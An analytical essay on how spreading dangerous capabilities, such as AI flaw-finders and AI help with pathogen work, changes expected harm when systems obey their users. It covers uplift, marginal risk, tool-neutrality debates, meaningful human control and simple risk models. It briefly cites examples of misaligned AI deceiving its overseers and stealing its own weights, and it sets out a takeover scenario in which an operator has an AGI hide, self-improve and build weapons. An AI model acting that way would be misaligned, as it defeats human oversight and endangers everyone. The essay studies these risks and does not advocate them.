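# How widely available dangerous capabilities change the balance of harm when people stay in control

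## What it means for harm to rise while people stay in control

A dual-use technology has a capability that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Encryption protects bank transfers but also hides extortionists, and a pesticide that saves a crop can kill a person who swallows it. Such a technology can increase harm even if it always does exactly what its user asks, because it puts harmful acts within reach of more people or makes them cheaper. It can also reduce harm, if it helps people protect themselves more than it helps others do damage. Most discussion of dangerous technology is instead about failures, such as a reactor melting down or an artificial intelligence (AI) system doing something nobody wanted. Whether a technology that works as intended raises or lowers harm is a much older question than AI, but AI has made it more pressing because one general-purpose model has many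 skills and an extra copy costs almost nothing.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with a technology that works as designed. An accident is unintended harm from a breakdown or from unforeseen effects of use. Misalignment, a term from AI research, covers systems that act against their operator's wishes.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind draw these distinctions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* by asking which actor, if any, has bad intent. Their example of misuse is a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns it out. Misalignment would be a system that gives its overseers convincing answers it knows to be wrong. They add structural risks,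 which arise from the interaction of many people, organizations and systems, with no single one at fault. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a similar division in the second *International AI Safety Report*: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that in misuse the system may function exactly as designed, and human intent creates the risk.

The subject here is misuse, and accidents and misalignment are discussed only for contrast. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help steal its own software. Accidents also tend to multiply as more people use a system. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study of AI companies' safety policies, notes this about models that give bad health advice. Shah and colleagues count as misuse only what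 goes against the developer's intent. That makes sense for a company deciding what to block, but it leaves out a developer who means harm. The definition used here includes that developer.

Human control here means that a system does what its operator intends and that the operator can direct and stop it. An operator can have this control and still intend harm, as a burglar does with a crowbar. The town's control over the burglar depends on police, locks, neighbors and the fact that most people have never learned to force a door.

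Making an AI system easier to control does not stop people from misusing it, and may make misuse easier, since a system that often ignores instructions isn't much use to a criminal. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes advanced AI as a country of geniuses in a data center. If that country simply follows instructions, he writes, it is "a country of mercenaries". In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle.

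### One program, two groups of users

Suppose a program can find security flaws in other software and write working code to exploit each one. It does what its user asks and stops on command. At first, only a hundred security professionals have it. Their employers know who they are, and they mostly use it to report flaws to software makers. Then someone publishes it, and anyone with a laptop can run it.

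Publishing the program leaves the program itself unchanged but changes its availability, meaning how many people can use a capability, given its price, the skill it needs and the rules on access. It also changes the option set of everyone who owns a laptop, meaning the acts open to a person and the cost and difficulty of each. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) also treats a system's raw capability and people's access to it as separate factors. Option sets change whether or not the published program shares the blame for a break-in that a person chose to commit, which is a question for the dispute over whether tools are neutral.

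Three different things can happen to those option sets, and arguments about dangerous technology often run them together.

- **A new harm becomes possible.** Suppose the program finds a kind of flaw that no human expert could find. Some attacks now exist that money could not previously buy. This happens while only the hundred professionals have the program, and one corrupt professional is enough.
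- **An old harm becomes cheaper.** A break-in that took an expert three weeks now takes an afternoon. The same people can attack more often, and a dentist's office that was never worth three weeks of work becomes worth an afternoon.
- **More people can commit it.** A teenager with a grudge and no training can now do what previously took a career to learn.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for another. Bengio and colleagues found that, up to late 2025, AI had mostly sped up or scaled existing methods of cyberattack and had not created new kinds. This finding is about how much effort attacks take, and it doesn't show how many newcomers have started carrying them out.

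Newcomers also differ from the people who already had the capability. The hundred professionals trained for years and have careers to lose. Amodei argues that the world has been protected from engineered plagues in a similar way, because the people able to release one are mostly disciplined specialists with promising careers, who rarely want to. He fears that AI will give a specialist's ability to people who have the motive but lack the discipline. The objection he takes most seriously is that being able to do harm doesn't make anyone do it. Disturbed people may lack the patience for months of work, and a plague can't be aimed and may infect its maker. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", since motives can change and one attacker would be enough. His worry is fair for plagues but weaker for break-ins, where a single extra attacker does limited damage and the number of willing people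 matters a good deal.

How long the professionals have the program to themselves also matters. Researchers use the term "diffusion lag" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading AI model and its availability to almost anyone. Defenders can use this time to make repairs. The lag ends permanently when the capability appears in an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download, run and alter. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can stop distributing such a model but can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

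### What stands in the way

A barrier is anything that stops a willing person from causing a harm. The flaw-finder acts on the usual ones very unevenly:

| Barrier | What the flaw-finder does to it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Supplies it: which flaws exist and where |
| Skill | Supplies much of it, by writing the attack code |
| Materials | Hardly matter in software, beyond a laptop |
| Money | Cuts the cost, since nobody has to hire an expert |
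| Time | Cuts weeks to hours |
| Helpers | Replaces the technical ones, but not someone to launder a ransom |
| Fear of being caught | Leaves it mostly in place |

Removing a barrier matters only if no other barrier still blocks the act. Someone who lacks only knowledge of a flaw becomes dangerous once the program is available, but someone who also has no way to collect a ransom may be no closer to a profitable crime. The effect of a new tool therefore depends on how many willing people are held back only by the barrier it removes, and nobody can determine that number from the tool alone. People can also partly substitute one resource for another, since money buys skill and patience can make up for a lack of money.

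Biology looks different from software because much of laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down, and because making a pathogen takes equipment and ingredients that no chatbot can deliver. Some experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite argue that these barriers still seriously hinder novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) divides the problem by type of actor. Lone actors gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their limited expertise and the physical work still hold them back. Organized groups can pool the skills and facilities needed to act on the same information. Insiders can get around checks and monitoring. States may gain little relative to what they can already do, though a modest gain on top of a large program could matter more in absolute terms.

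A barrier can also be much weaker in practice than it appears. Companies that make DNA to order are a natural choke point, meaning a scarce material, service or supplier that everyone who wants a capability must go through. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 such companies filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When a choke point fails like this, the knowledge barrier prevents more harm than it seems to, and removing it is more dangerous.

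### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a technology than with what they already had, usually the internet. To measure it for the flaw-finder, a researcher could give fifty novices the program and fifty others a search engine, then count each group's successful break-ins on a practice network. Organizations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research institute RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute for help that bad actors get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI for differences between versions of a model. The word also implies a gain, though a trial may find none.

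Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools allow. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step procedure for assessing it. An analyst identifies the attackers and their method, sets out how much of the risk already exists and which defenses are in place, and only then looks for evidence that the new technology adds risk. The analyst then judges how easily defenders could adapt and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to automated flaw-finding and noted that attackers had long had automated tools. They judged that the open-weight models of early 2024 added little risk, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk and no good defense in sight.

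Much depends on what counts as an "existing tool". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list the baselines that AI developers use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose a slightly better flaw-finding tool comes out every year. Each one adds almost nothing compared with its predecessor, but the tenth adds a great deal compared with the world before the first. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" pattern, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to such comparisons most strongly for open-weight models, because nobody can reverse the release if the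 comparison turns out to have understated the added risk.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, on paper only, with help from either the company's new model or an existing one, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged that the sample was tiny and included one large outlier. Two models can produce similar results in such a comparison because neither helps or because both do, and only a group without AI or a fixed standard of success can show which is true. GovAI observes that marginal risk, the amount a new model adds, is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, the total amount. That may explain why marginal risk is a popular measure, even though people are exposed to the total.

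### Counting both sides

Substitution means switching to another method when one becomes less available. If a government withdrew the flaw-finder, some attackers would go back to tricking employees out of their passwords, so harm would fall by less than the amount attackers had been doing with the program. Likewise, when the program spreads, some people who break in with it would have broken in anyway, so a count of flaw-finder attacks overstates how many attacks it added.

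The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending in a given field. A list of software flaws can help the owner fix them or help an attacker exploit them. Kapoor and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must deal with all of them, but that defenders have better access to their own systems. Corsi and colleagues stress that the same AI system can favor attack in one field and defense in another, and that restricting access limits protective uses along with harmful ones.

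The balance of harm must therefore count harms prevented as well as harms caused. In an invented example, there are 1,000 break-ins a year before the program's release. Afterwards, newcomers add 300 and experienced criminals, working faster, add 100, while owners who run the program on their own software prevent 600. Misuse has risen by 400, but total break-ins have fallen to 800. If the owners are slow and prevent only 250, the total rises to 1,150. The program, its users' control over it and the number of criminals are the same in both cases.

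One break-in that shuts down a hospital outweighs many that deface a website. Formal models account for this by multiplying the probability of each harm by its severity to get an expected harm. The gains and losses may also fall on different people, since large firms patch quickly and small businesses, such as dental practices, don't. Benefits that prevent no harm, such as cheaper software, aren't counted in this balance, but anyone deciding on a release has to weigh them. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure offers no way to do so.

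### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish what counts as contributing to a harm and who is responsible for it, but it can't quantify the harm. Formal models show which quantities matter and how they combine, though their outputs are only as good as their inputs, which come from other sources.

Natural experiments, where a law or an accident changed access in one place but not in another, come closest to measuring how access affects real harm by people with real motives. They also capture substitution, where people switch from one method to another. But results about guns or pesticides are hard to apply to software. Case histories show mechanisms that nobody would have predicted, but historians rarely write about weapons that went unused.

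Controlled trials can isolate the effect of AI access because they assign it at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out what a reader should check: whether the trial measured the right thing, whether AI access caused the difference, whether the result carries over to other people and settings, and whether the sample was large enough. All of these cause problems in practice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now contain AI, so a group limited to "internet only" may get AI help anyway. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) lacked statistical power, possibly because novices found the laboratory tasks harder than experts had predicted. Newer models had also appeared by the time it was published. Bengio and colleagues explain that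 researchers have to use harmless stand-in tasks because the real ones could breach weapons treaties. Trials also measure only what volunteers are able to do, so they can't show how many people want to do harm.

Capability tests, which give tasks to the AI system alone, are cheap and repeatable. They overstate ability when the answers were in the training data and understate it when testers fail to get the model's best performance. They also don't measure what a person could do with the system's help. Records of real misuse show cases where one person had both the motive and the ability to cause harm. But they omit undetected misuse, and they can't show what the offender would have done without AI. A rise in recorded attacks may also just reflect better detection, as Bengio and colleagues point out. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on surveys and interviews with researchers, reports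 that incident records offer signs of coming risk but that solid evidence of harm at scale is still missing.

Forecasts put numbers on events that have no track record. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a careful way to do this, which is to estimate the risk without AI from historical frequencies and past cases, have experts review that estimate, and then estimate how much risk AI adds. The last step still relies largely on judgment. Attempts to limit access or strengthen defenses are the most direct tests of policy, but their effects are hard to isolate because several things usually change at once and there is no record of what stopped an attack that never happened.

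## Arguments over whether tools are neutral

Suppose a stranger uses the published flaw-finder to break into a hospital's network. The stranger is plainly to blame, but philosophers disagree about whether there is also something wrong with the program or the decision to publish it. The view that a tool is never good or bad in itself is called the value-neutrality thesis, and its popular form is the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, notes that scientists and engineers sometimes use the thesis to defend unrestricted research. On this view, anyone worried about misuse should restrain the people who would misuse a technology, not its inventors.

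### The case for neutrality

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the thesis a full defense in a 2014 paper titled after the slogan. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. An artifact contains values in a meaningful sense only if people can find those values by examining it.
2. People can't find values by examining artifacts.
3. So artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

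For Pitt, a value is a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. His main example is a set of low highway bridges on Long Island. Langdon Winner had claimed that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who relied on buses to reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story. Pitt argues that the blueprint shows the height only as a number, with nothing to mark it as more racist than the depth of the roadbed, so any racism was in Moses.

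Miller rejects both premises. He argues that a value can be present even if nobody can detect it, and that low bridges would keep people out more effectively if nobody noticed why they were low. He also thinks people often can detect values. In his view, an artifact embodies a value if some value-laden function needs physical features that nothing else reasonably justifies. Bars across a city bench that stop homeless people from lying down plausibly meet this condition. The flaw-finder doesn't, because an attacker and a network's owner need exactly the same features. Miller offers the condition only as a sufficient one, so failing it doesn't prove a tool neutral, but his argument is weaker for dual-use tools.

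Pitt's argument is about where values are located, and it has no direct bearing on how much harm a tool leads to. Morrow, who opposes the thesis, restates it in terms of consequences. He calls a preference "vicious" if a person deserves condemnation just for having it, and "minimally decent" otherwise. The thesis is then that an invention can have bad consequences on balance only if some people have vicious preferences that affect how they use it, or if decent people use it in ignorance. (A mirror-image clause covers good consequences.) The argument he gives on its behalf is simple:

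1. An invention affects the world only when somebody uses it, or reacts to the chance that somebody will.
2. A user who knowingly brings about something bad on balance has vicious preferences.
3. A user who does so unknowingly acts from ignorance.
4. So the bad effects of any invention come from its users' preferences or ignorance.

Morrow grants that a technology can count as neutral even if its effects are bad on balance and anyone could have foreseen them. Even the Nazi gas chambers might count as neutral, since nobody would have built them without vicious preferences.

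Misuse therefore can't refute the thesis, because a neutrality theorist can nearly always blame it on someone's vicious preference. The theorist can accept the 300 extra break-ins by newcomers in the invented example above, and even predict them before publication, while blaming each one on the person who committed it. Much of the dispute is about blame, and the two sides can agree completely about effects.

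### Options, costs and consciences

The main alternative to neutrality doesn't claim that tools are to blame. Illies and Meijers, in *Artefacts without Agency* (2009), and an expanded chapter published in 2014, reject the idea that a gun and a gunman share moral agency. Nobody puts the pistol in prison. They look instead at what they call an action scheme, essentially a person's option set together with how attractive each act is. A speed bump leaves a late driver free to go fast but makes that much less appealing. Their argument runs:

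1. Artifacts change which acts are open to people and how attractive each act is.
2. People are responsible for how they intentionally change the options of others, as well as for what they do themselves.
3. So artifacts matter morally, and the people who design and introduce them bear some responsibility for the options they create.

Illies and Meijers call this "second-order responsibility". The stranger who breaks into the hospital is no less guilty because the publisher is also responsible. They think second-order responsibility can be the more serious of the two. For example, Fagin, who teaches Oliver Twist to pick pockets, is more to blame than Oliver.

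It's hard to deny that artifacts change people's options, but whether anyone is responsible for that change is more contentious. In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) conclude that artifacts are neutral tools. They object that only actions can be right or wrong, not ranges of possible actions, and that an earthquake also changes people's options though nobody is responsible for it. Illies and Meijers reply that responsibility begins only where somebody's intentional act brought about the change. They also think it natural to judge a situation in which every option kills someone as worse than one with a harmless option. This reply seems right, at least for anyone who cares about consequences, since changing what people can do has consequences like any other act. Their theory has a more practical weakness, which is that nearly everything people make changes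 somebody's options, and the theory gives no way to tell how much responsibility falls on a steelmaker, a locksmith or the publisher of a hacking tool.

The account does identify factors that a count of who has access would miss. An option that a person doesn't know about isn't part of their action scheme, so publicizing a tool can matter as much as making it available to download. A tool's effects can also work against its purpose. Illies and Meijers observe that many people left their lights on because energy-saving bulbs made it cheap to do so.

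Pols, in *How artefacts influence our actions*, distinguishes two ways an artifact can influence a person. It can change the number and quality of the person's options, and it can change how likely the person is to take one. Some philosophers think a weapon has the second kind of influence because it changes how its owner feels. Miller reports that the rifle he carried for about three years in a non-combat military role felt like a heavy broomstick. He also cites Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager felt like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Two recollections can't show which experience is typical, and natural experiments with firearms are a better guide to how access affects deaths. But if some tools do change their owners' motives, then the number of willing people isn't fixed, and estimates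 that treat it as fixed will be too low.

Morrow's own argument against neutrality needs no change in motives. He treats an invention as anything that lowers the cost of reaching some goal, where cost includes time, effort and emotional strain as well as money:

1. People do more of what becomes cheaper relative to their other options.
2. Some acts benefit each person who does them but leave everyone worse off when many do them, and others bring a small pleasure now at a larger cost later.
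3. Ordinary people with no vicious preferences will do such things when they become cheap enough, even if they know the consequences.
4. So an invention can have bad consequences on balance without vicious preferences or ignorance.

Industrial fishing is his clearest case. Modern methods make it easy to overfish a large fishery, which was difficult with traditional ones, and no single crew gains by holding back if the others don't, since the fish will disappear anyway. Nuclear weapons were similar in that each country had a reason to build them, even though the chance of collective annihilation rose as more did so. His example of short-sighted behavior, people watching television instead of learning an instrument, is less convincing because it depends on a debatable view of how best to spend an evening.

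A defender of neutrality can answer that refusing to sacrifice for the common good is itself a vice. Morrow responds that morality can't require constant sacrifice, least of all when one person's sacrifice would achieve nothing. He adds that even if these failings deserved condemnation, nearly everyone has them, so blaming them for a technology's effects would be like blaming the harm from a toxic insecticide on people's susceptibility to poison. This is a good answer, and the fishing case does refute the thesis as he states it. But overfishing isn't misuse, so the refutation doesn't settle the case of the hospital break-in.

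The part of Morrow's paper most relevant to misuse is an extension he only sketches. He suggests that most people have a real but limited aversion to acting unethically, which a model can represent as a penalty they subtract from the value of doing so. To take an invented example, suppose a break-in is worth 10 units to a person and takes 7 units of effort. The person will break in if the remaining 3 units exceed their penalty. If the flaw-finder cuts the effort to 2 units, 8 units remain, so everyone whose penalty is between 3 and 8 will now break in too, although nobody's character has changed. The increase in misuse depends on how many people are in that range.

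Morrow claims that his approach can predict whether efficient bulbs will raise total energy use, given figures for supply and demand, while Illies and Meijers's can only explain why they might. Such figures are much harder to get for crime.

Neither side's view of blame settles whether to restrict access. A town can hold a burglar wholly responsible and still restrict the sale of lock-picking tools, because restricting tools may be easier than reforming burglars. Rejecting neutrality doesn't commit anyone to controls either. Morrow, who rejects it, gives two reasons why mostly unrestricted research might be best: inventors can't foresee how people will use their work far into the future, and the threat of punishment would discourage useful inventions.

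### Meaningful human control and malicious users

Illies and Meijers ask what makers owe for the options they create, while other philosophers ask what it takes for people to control a machine. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets after launch without further human action. The idea won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required. Having a person in the process is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the same point about people supervising systems far faster than themselves.

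Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for such control. They start from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an act if the process behind it can respond to reasons and is their own. The requirement to respond to reasons isn't met when, for example, someone sees why they should go outside to help an injured stranger but can't because of agoraphobia.

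Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. This means the system would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different, so getting the right result is not enough. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but only by checking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that hits a legitimate target but would have fired even if children had been there fails the condition for the same reason.

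The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person need not have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when the car crashes, but is responsible because they had chosen to drink.

A system could apparently meet both conditions while helping the stranger attack the hospital. Tracing is easier here than in most accidents, because the stranger chose the target and understood what the program would do. The police may never identify the stranger, but that is a failure of detection. Tracking is more complicated, because it depends on whose reasons count. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, a later paper on self-driving cars, explains tracking as responsiveness to the reasons, intentions and goals of a system's designated controllers. A flaw-finding program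 that obeys a criminal meets that standard very well.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result, at least in part. They write that a system under meaningful human control may still pursue bad goals, because control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. On this view, protection from the stranger has to come from elsewhere, such as law, security or limits on access.

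Their account also allows a more ambitious reply, because it requires the system to track the *relevant moral* reasons, which may belong to designers or lawmakers rather than the operator. An intention to extort money from a hospital is hardly a moral reason. A flaw-finder that ignores every reason against the attack would then fail the tracking condition, while one that refused the order could pass. The drawback of this reply is that people who disagree about morality will also disagree about whether a system is under control. *Reasons for meaningful human control* raises the further difficulty that, if tracking is to help assign responsibility, the framework must treat reasons as relative to particular people, which conflicts with many forms of consequentialism. That would make it even more important to specify whose reasons count, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open.

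A program that refuses to attack hospitals gives its operator less control and lawmakers more. Using the word "control" for both hides the conflict between the operator and lawmakers.

### Many people with obedient AIs

The AI version of this problem appears in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* Herd imagines that the technical problem of making AI follow instructions has been solved for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work. His argument, in outline, is:

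1. The first AGIs will probably take orders from the people in charge of them, since those people like power and an obedient system seems easier to build than one with good values of its own.
2. Those people probably won't use the first AGI to stop everyone else from building one.
3. So more and more people will command AGIs that can improve themselves.
4. Any of them can order an AGI to hide, improve itself and develop weapons until it can take over, and whoever does this first probably wins.
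5. So sooner or later somebody is likely to do it, with catastrophic results.

Every AI in this scenario does what its operator wants. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, even though all of them would be better off if they cooperated. A fairly decent person might strike first out of fear that somebody worse will. Morrow describes the same trap with nuclear weapons, but here the number of players is growing and there is only one round. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a more general version of this worry.

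Herd and his readers use the term "pivotal act" for stopping everyone else from building AGI. He doubts it will happen because, if AI improves gradually, the first AGI will have only fairly conventional means, such as sabotaging rival projects through their software and then monitoring everyone. That could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge may not have the nerve to try. One commenter saw a contradiction, because if the first attacker wins, a pivotal act must be feasible, and if a pivotal act is too hard, an attacker can't win in any lasting way either. Someone replying in the same thread conceded much of this but pointed out that an act can be possible and still be difficult and bloody, so cautious leaders may put it off until the worst person does it. This reply rescues the argument only if ruthless people will attempt an act that cautious leaders avoid.

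Another commenter doubted that attack has such a large advantage, and thought only biotechnology comes close. This is probably the most important objection. Herd supports the assumption by arguing that explosions are easier to set off by surprise than to stop, and that an AGI could avoid any defense by building factories underground or far from Earth. These are possibilities rather than evidence, and Herd gives little weight to what the defenders' own AGIs could do in the meantime. If defenders can usually detect or survive a first strike, there is much less reason to launch one.

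Other readers hoped the AIs' advice would help. An obedient AGI that foresaw disaster would presumably warn its user, and might find a way to cooperate that people had missed. That could well help with leaders who are about to attack out of fear or miscalculation, but not with someone who understands the consequences and wants them. Some suggested ordering the AIs to do the right thing, or to adopt the goals of humanity as a whole, and building an alliance around the AIs that did so. But another commenter noted that anyone with an openly available model can easily remove its good values and keep its abilities, so the plan depends on the ethics of whoever has a copy.

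Herd cites nuclear deterrence, the closest precedent, and writes that the world has survived it so far, "but with only nine participants to date". A commenter replied that more participants might strengthen deterrence, because everyone else has a reason to unite against an aggressor. This works only if the others can identify the aggressor and the aggressor has something to lose. Governments usually meet both conditions, but a private person with a hidden AGI may not meet either.

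After the discussion, Herd added that none of the suggestions seemed workable to him. He thought people could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, with a handful of such systems under a few governments. His remaining hope was that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI would see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium on building more, and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept the moratorium. He did not estimate how much the danger grows with each additional person who has an AGI. That depends on how likely each person is to attack and how often an attack would succeed.

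## Models of how many people could cause harm

Herd's argument leaves open how much danger each extra person with a dangerous capability adds. The simplest way to estimate it is to multiply four numbers:

expected harm per year = people with access × share who try in a year × chance of success × damage per success

The product of the first three is the expected number of successful attacks in a year, or λ (lambda). Anterola, Ball and colleagues use a similar formula for AI misuse in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), but they count attempts directly instead of starting from people. They use it to calculate AI's marginal risk, then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how openly the developer has released the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's online service and lower for one restricted to trusted users. It can exceed 1 for an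 open-weight model, because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Their figures for cyberattacks are partly their own illustrative guesses, and they found too little evidence to defend any number for biology.

### From a thousand specialists to ten million people

Suppose 1,000 specialists have a dangerous capability. One in a million people with the capability tries to do harm with it in a given year, and a tenth of attempts succeed. Then

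λ = 1,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

which is one success every 10,000 years on average. Now suppose 10 million people get the capability and nothing else changes:

λ = 10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 1

With an average of one successful attack a year, some years will have none and others several. Each of the 10 million people has a one in 10 million chance of succeeding in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that nobody succeeds is 0.9999999 raised to the power of 10 million, which is about 37%. For an average of λ successes a year, the chance of none is very close to e^−λ, where e is about 2.718, so the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^−λ.

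| People with access | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |

People's malice and skill stay the same in this example. While successful attacks are rare, the chance of one grows in proportion to access. Once λ passes 1, that chance levels off near certainty, but the number of attacks keeps growing. The chance of a first attack matters most for plagues, while the number of attacks matters most for break-ins.

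The 63% chance of at least one success in a year assumes that people act independently. If one attack inspires others, the same average number of attacks comes in clusters, so more years pass with none and the bad years are worse. Uncertainty about the inputs also lowers the chance. If λ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9, its average is still 1 and expected harm is unchanged, but the chance of at least one success next year falls to 47%.

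The share of people who try is the hardest input to estimate, and in this example it is made up. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI changes each factor in one attack scenario, and used language models to simulate experts for other scenarios. The human experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often each one attacks, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. So the inputs that matter most for the effect of wider access are among the least certain.

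Murray and colleagues estimated that AI raised the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios they modeled, but they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. More attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage all contributed to the increase. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

### Newcomers, specialists and rare large attacks

Ten million newcomers are unlikely to succeed as often per attempt as a thousand specialists, so a better model calculates λ separately for each group and adds the results. If the specialists still succeed in a tenth of attempts but the newcomers succeed in only one in a thousand, the newcomers add about 0.01 successes a year, and their chance of at least one is 1% instead of 63%. That is still about a hundred times the original risk, because there are ten thousand times as many newcomers as specialists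 and their success rate is only a hundred times lower.

Newcomers may also differ from specialists in intent. Amodei fears that they will be more willing to do harm, while Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes nearly the opposite. He models a lone attacker or very small group starting an epidemic. He estimates that each year about 0.3 in a million people with a PhD in laboratory biology would try to make a virus for this purpose, compared with 0.03 in a million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and 0.01 in a million among everyone else. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Righetti counts only people who would put at least a month of work into this method, and an untrained person who wants to kill would plausibly choose an easier one.

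His model multiplies six numbers: how many people have the money and education, how many of them could do the laboratory work, how many could do it without being stopped, how many would try, how often a release would grow into an epidemic, and how many people an epidemic would kill. In a scenario where AI coaches users in both the laboratory work and the planning, the share of people with science degrees who could do the laboratory work rises from 1% to 11%, and the number of people worldwide who could carry out the work rises from 89,000 to 981,000.

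The yearly chance of such an epidemic rises less, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because the newcomers are less likely to try, even though Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the rate at which they try. If his central figures for group size, laboratory skill and intent are multiplied together, biology PhDs make up about half of the technically capable people who try in a year without AI, and about a tenth with it. The estimates are very uncertain. His 90% range for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15%, which is his central estimate without AI, to 13%.

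Skill and intent also interact, because people give up when an attack takes too much effort. From records of past plots and a survey, Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those who would put in one month, 32% would put in three, 8% would put in a year and 4% would put in two years. At these rates, a tool that cut a year's work to three months would quadruple the number of people who see it through, even if no more people wanted to do harm. This partly answers the objection that disturbed people lack the patience for such work, since a tool can reduce the patience they need.

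Multiplying by an average damage per success can also mislead, because a few attacks cause most of the damage. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports that deaths in terrorist attacks and wars follow a power law, a pattern in which small events are common and enormous ones are rare but not negligible. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, 990 kill one person each, nine kill 100 each and one kills 10,000. That one attack causes 84% of the deaths, and the average is about 12 deaths per attack. A researcher whose records omit it would calculate an average of about two. If newcomers add only small attacks, the number of attacks can rise steeply while total deaths rise much less. If a technology instead enables everyone to carry out the largest attacks, averages from past attacks are almost useless for predicting future deaths.

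### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they've drawn it, because they can't uninvent a technology.

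Bostrom's main thought experiment is called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction that makes atomic bombs possible. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make a bomb.

Szilard would have tried to keep the idea secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery on their own. Glass, metal and batteries were too common to confiscate. Bostrom thinks extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would eventually have destroyed many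 cities. In his optimistic version, society survives without glass or electricity, and with constant police raids and execution on the spot for anyone caught with forbidden materials.

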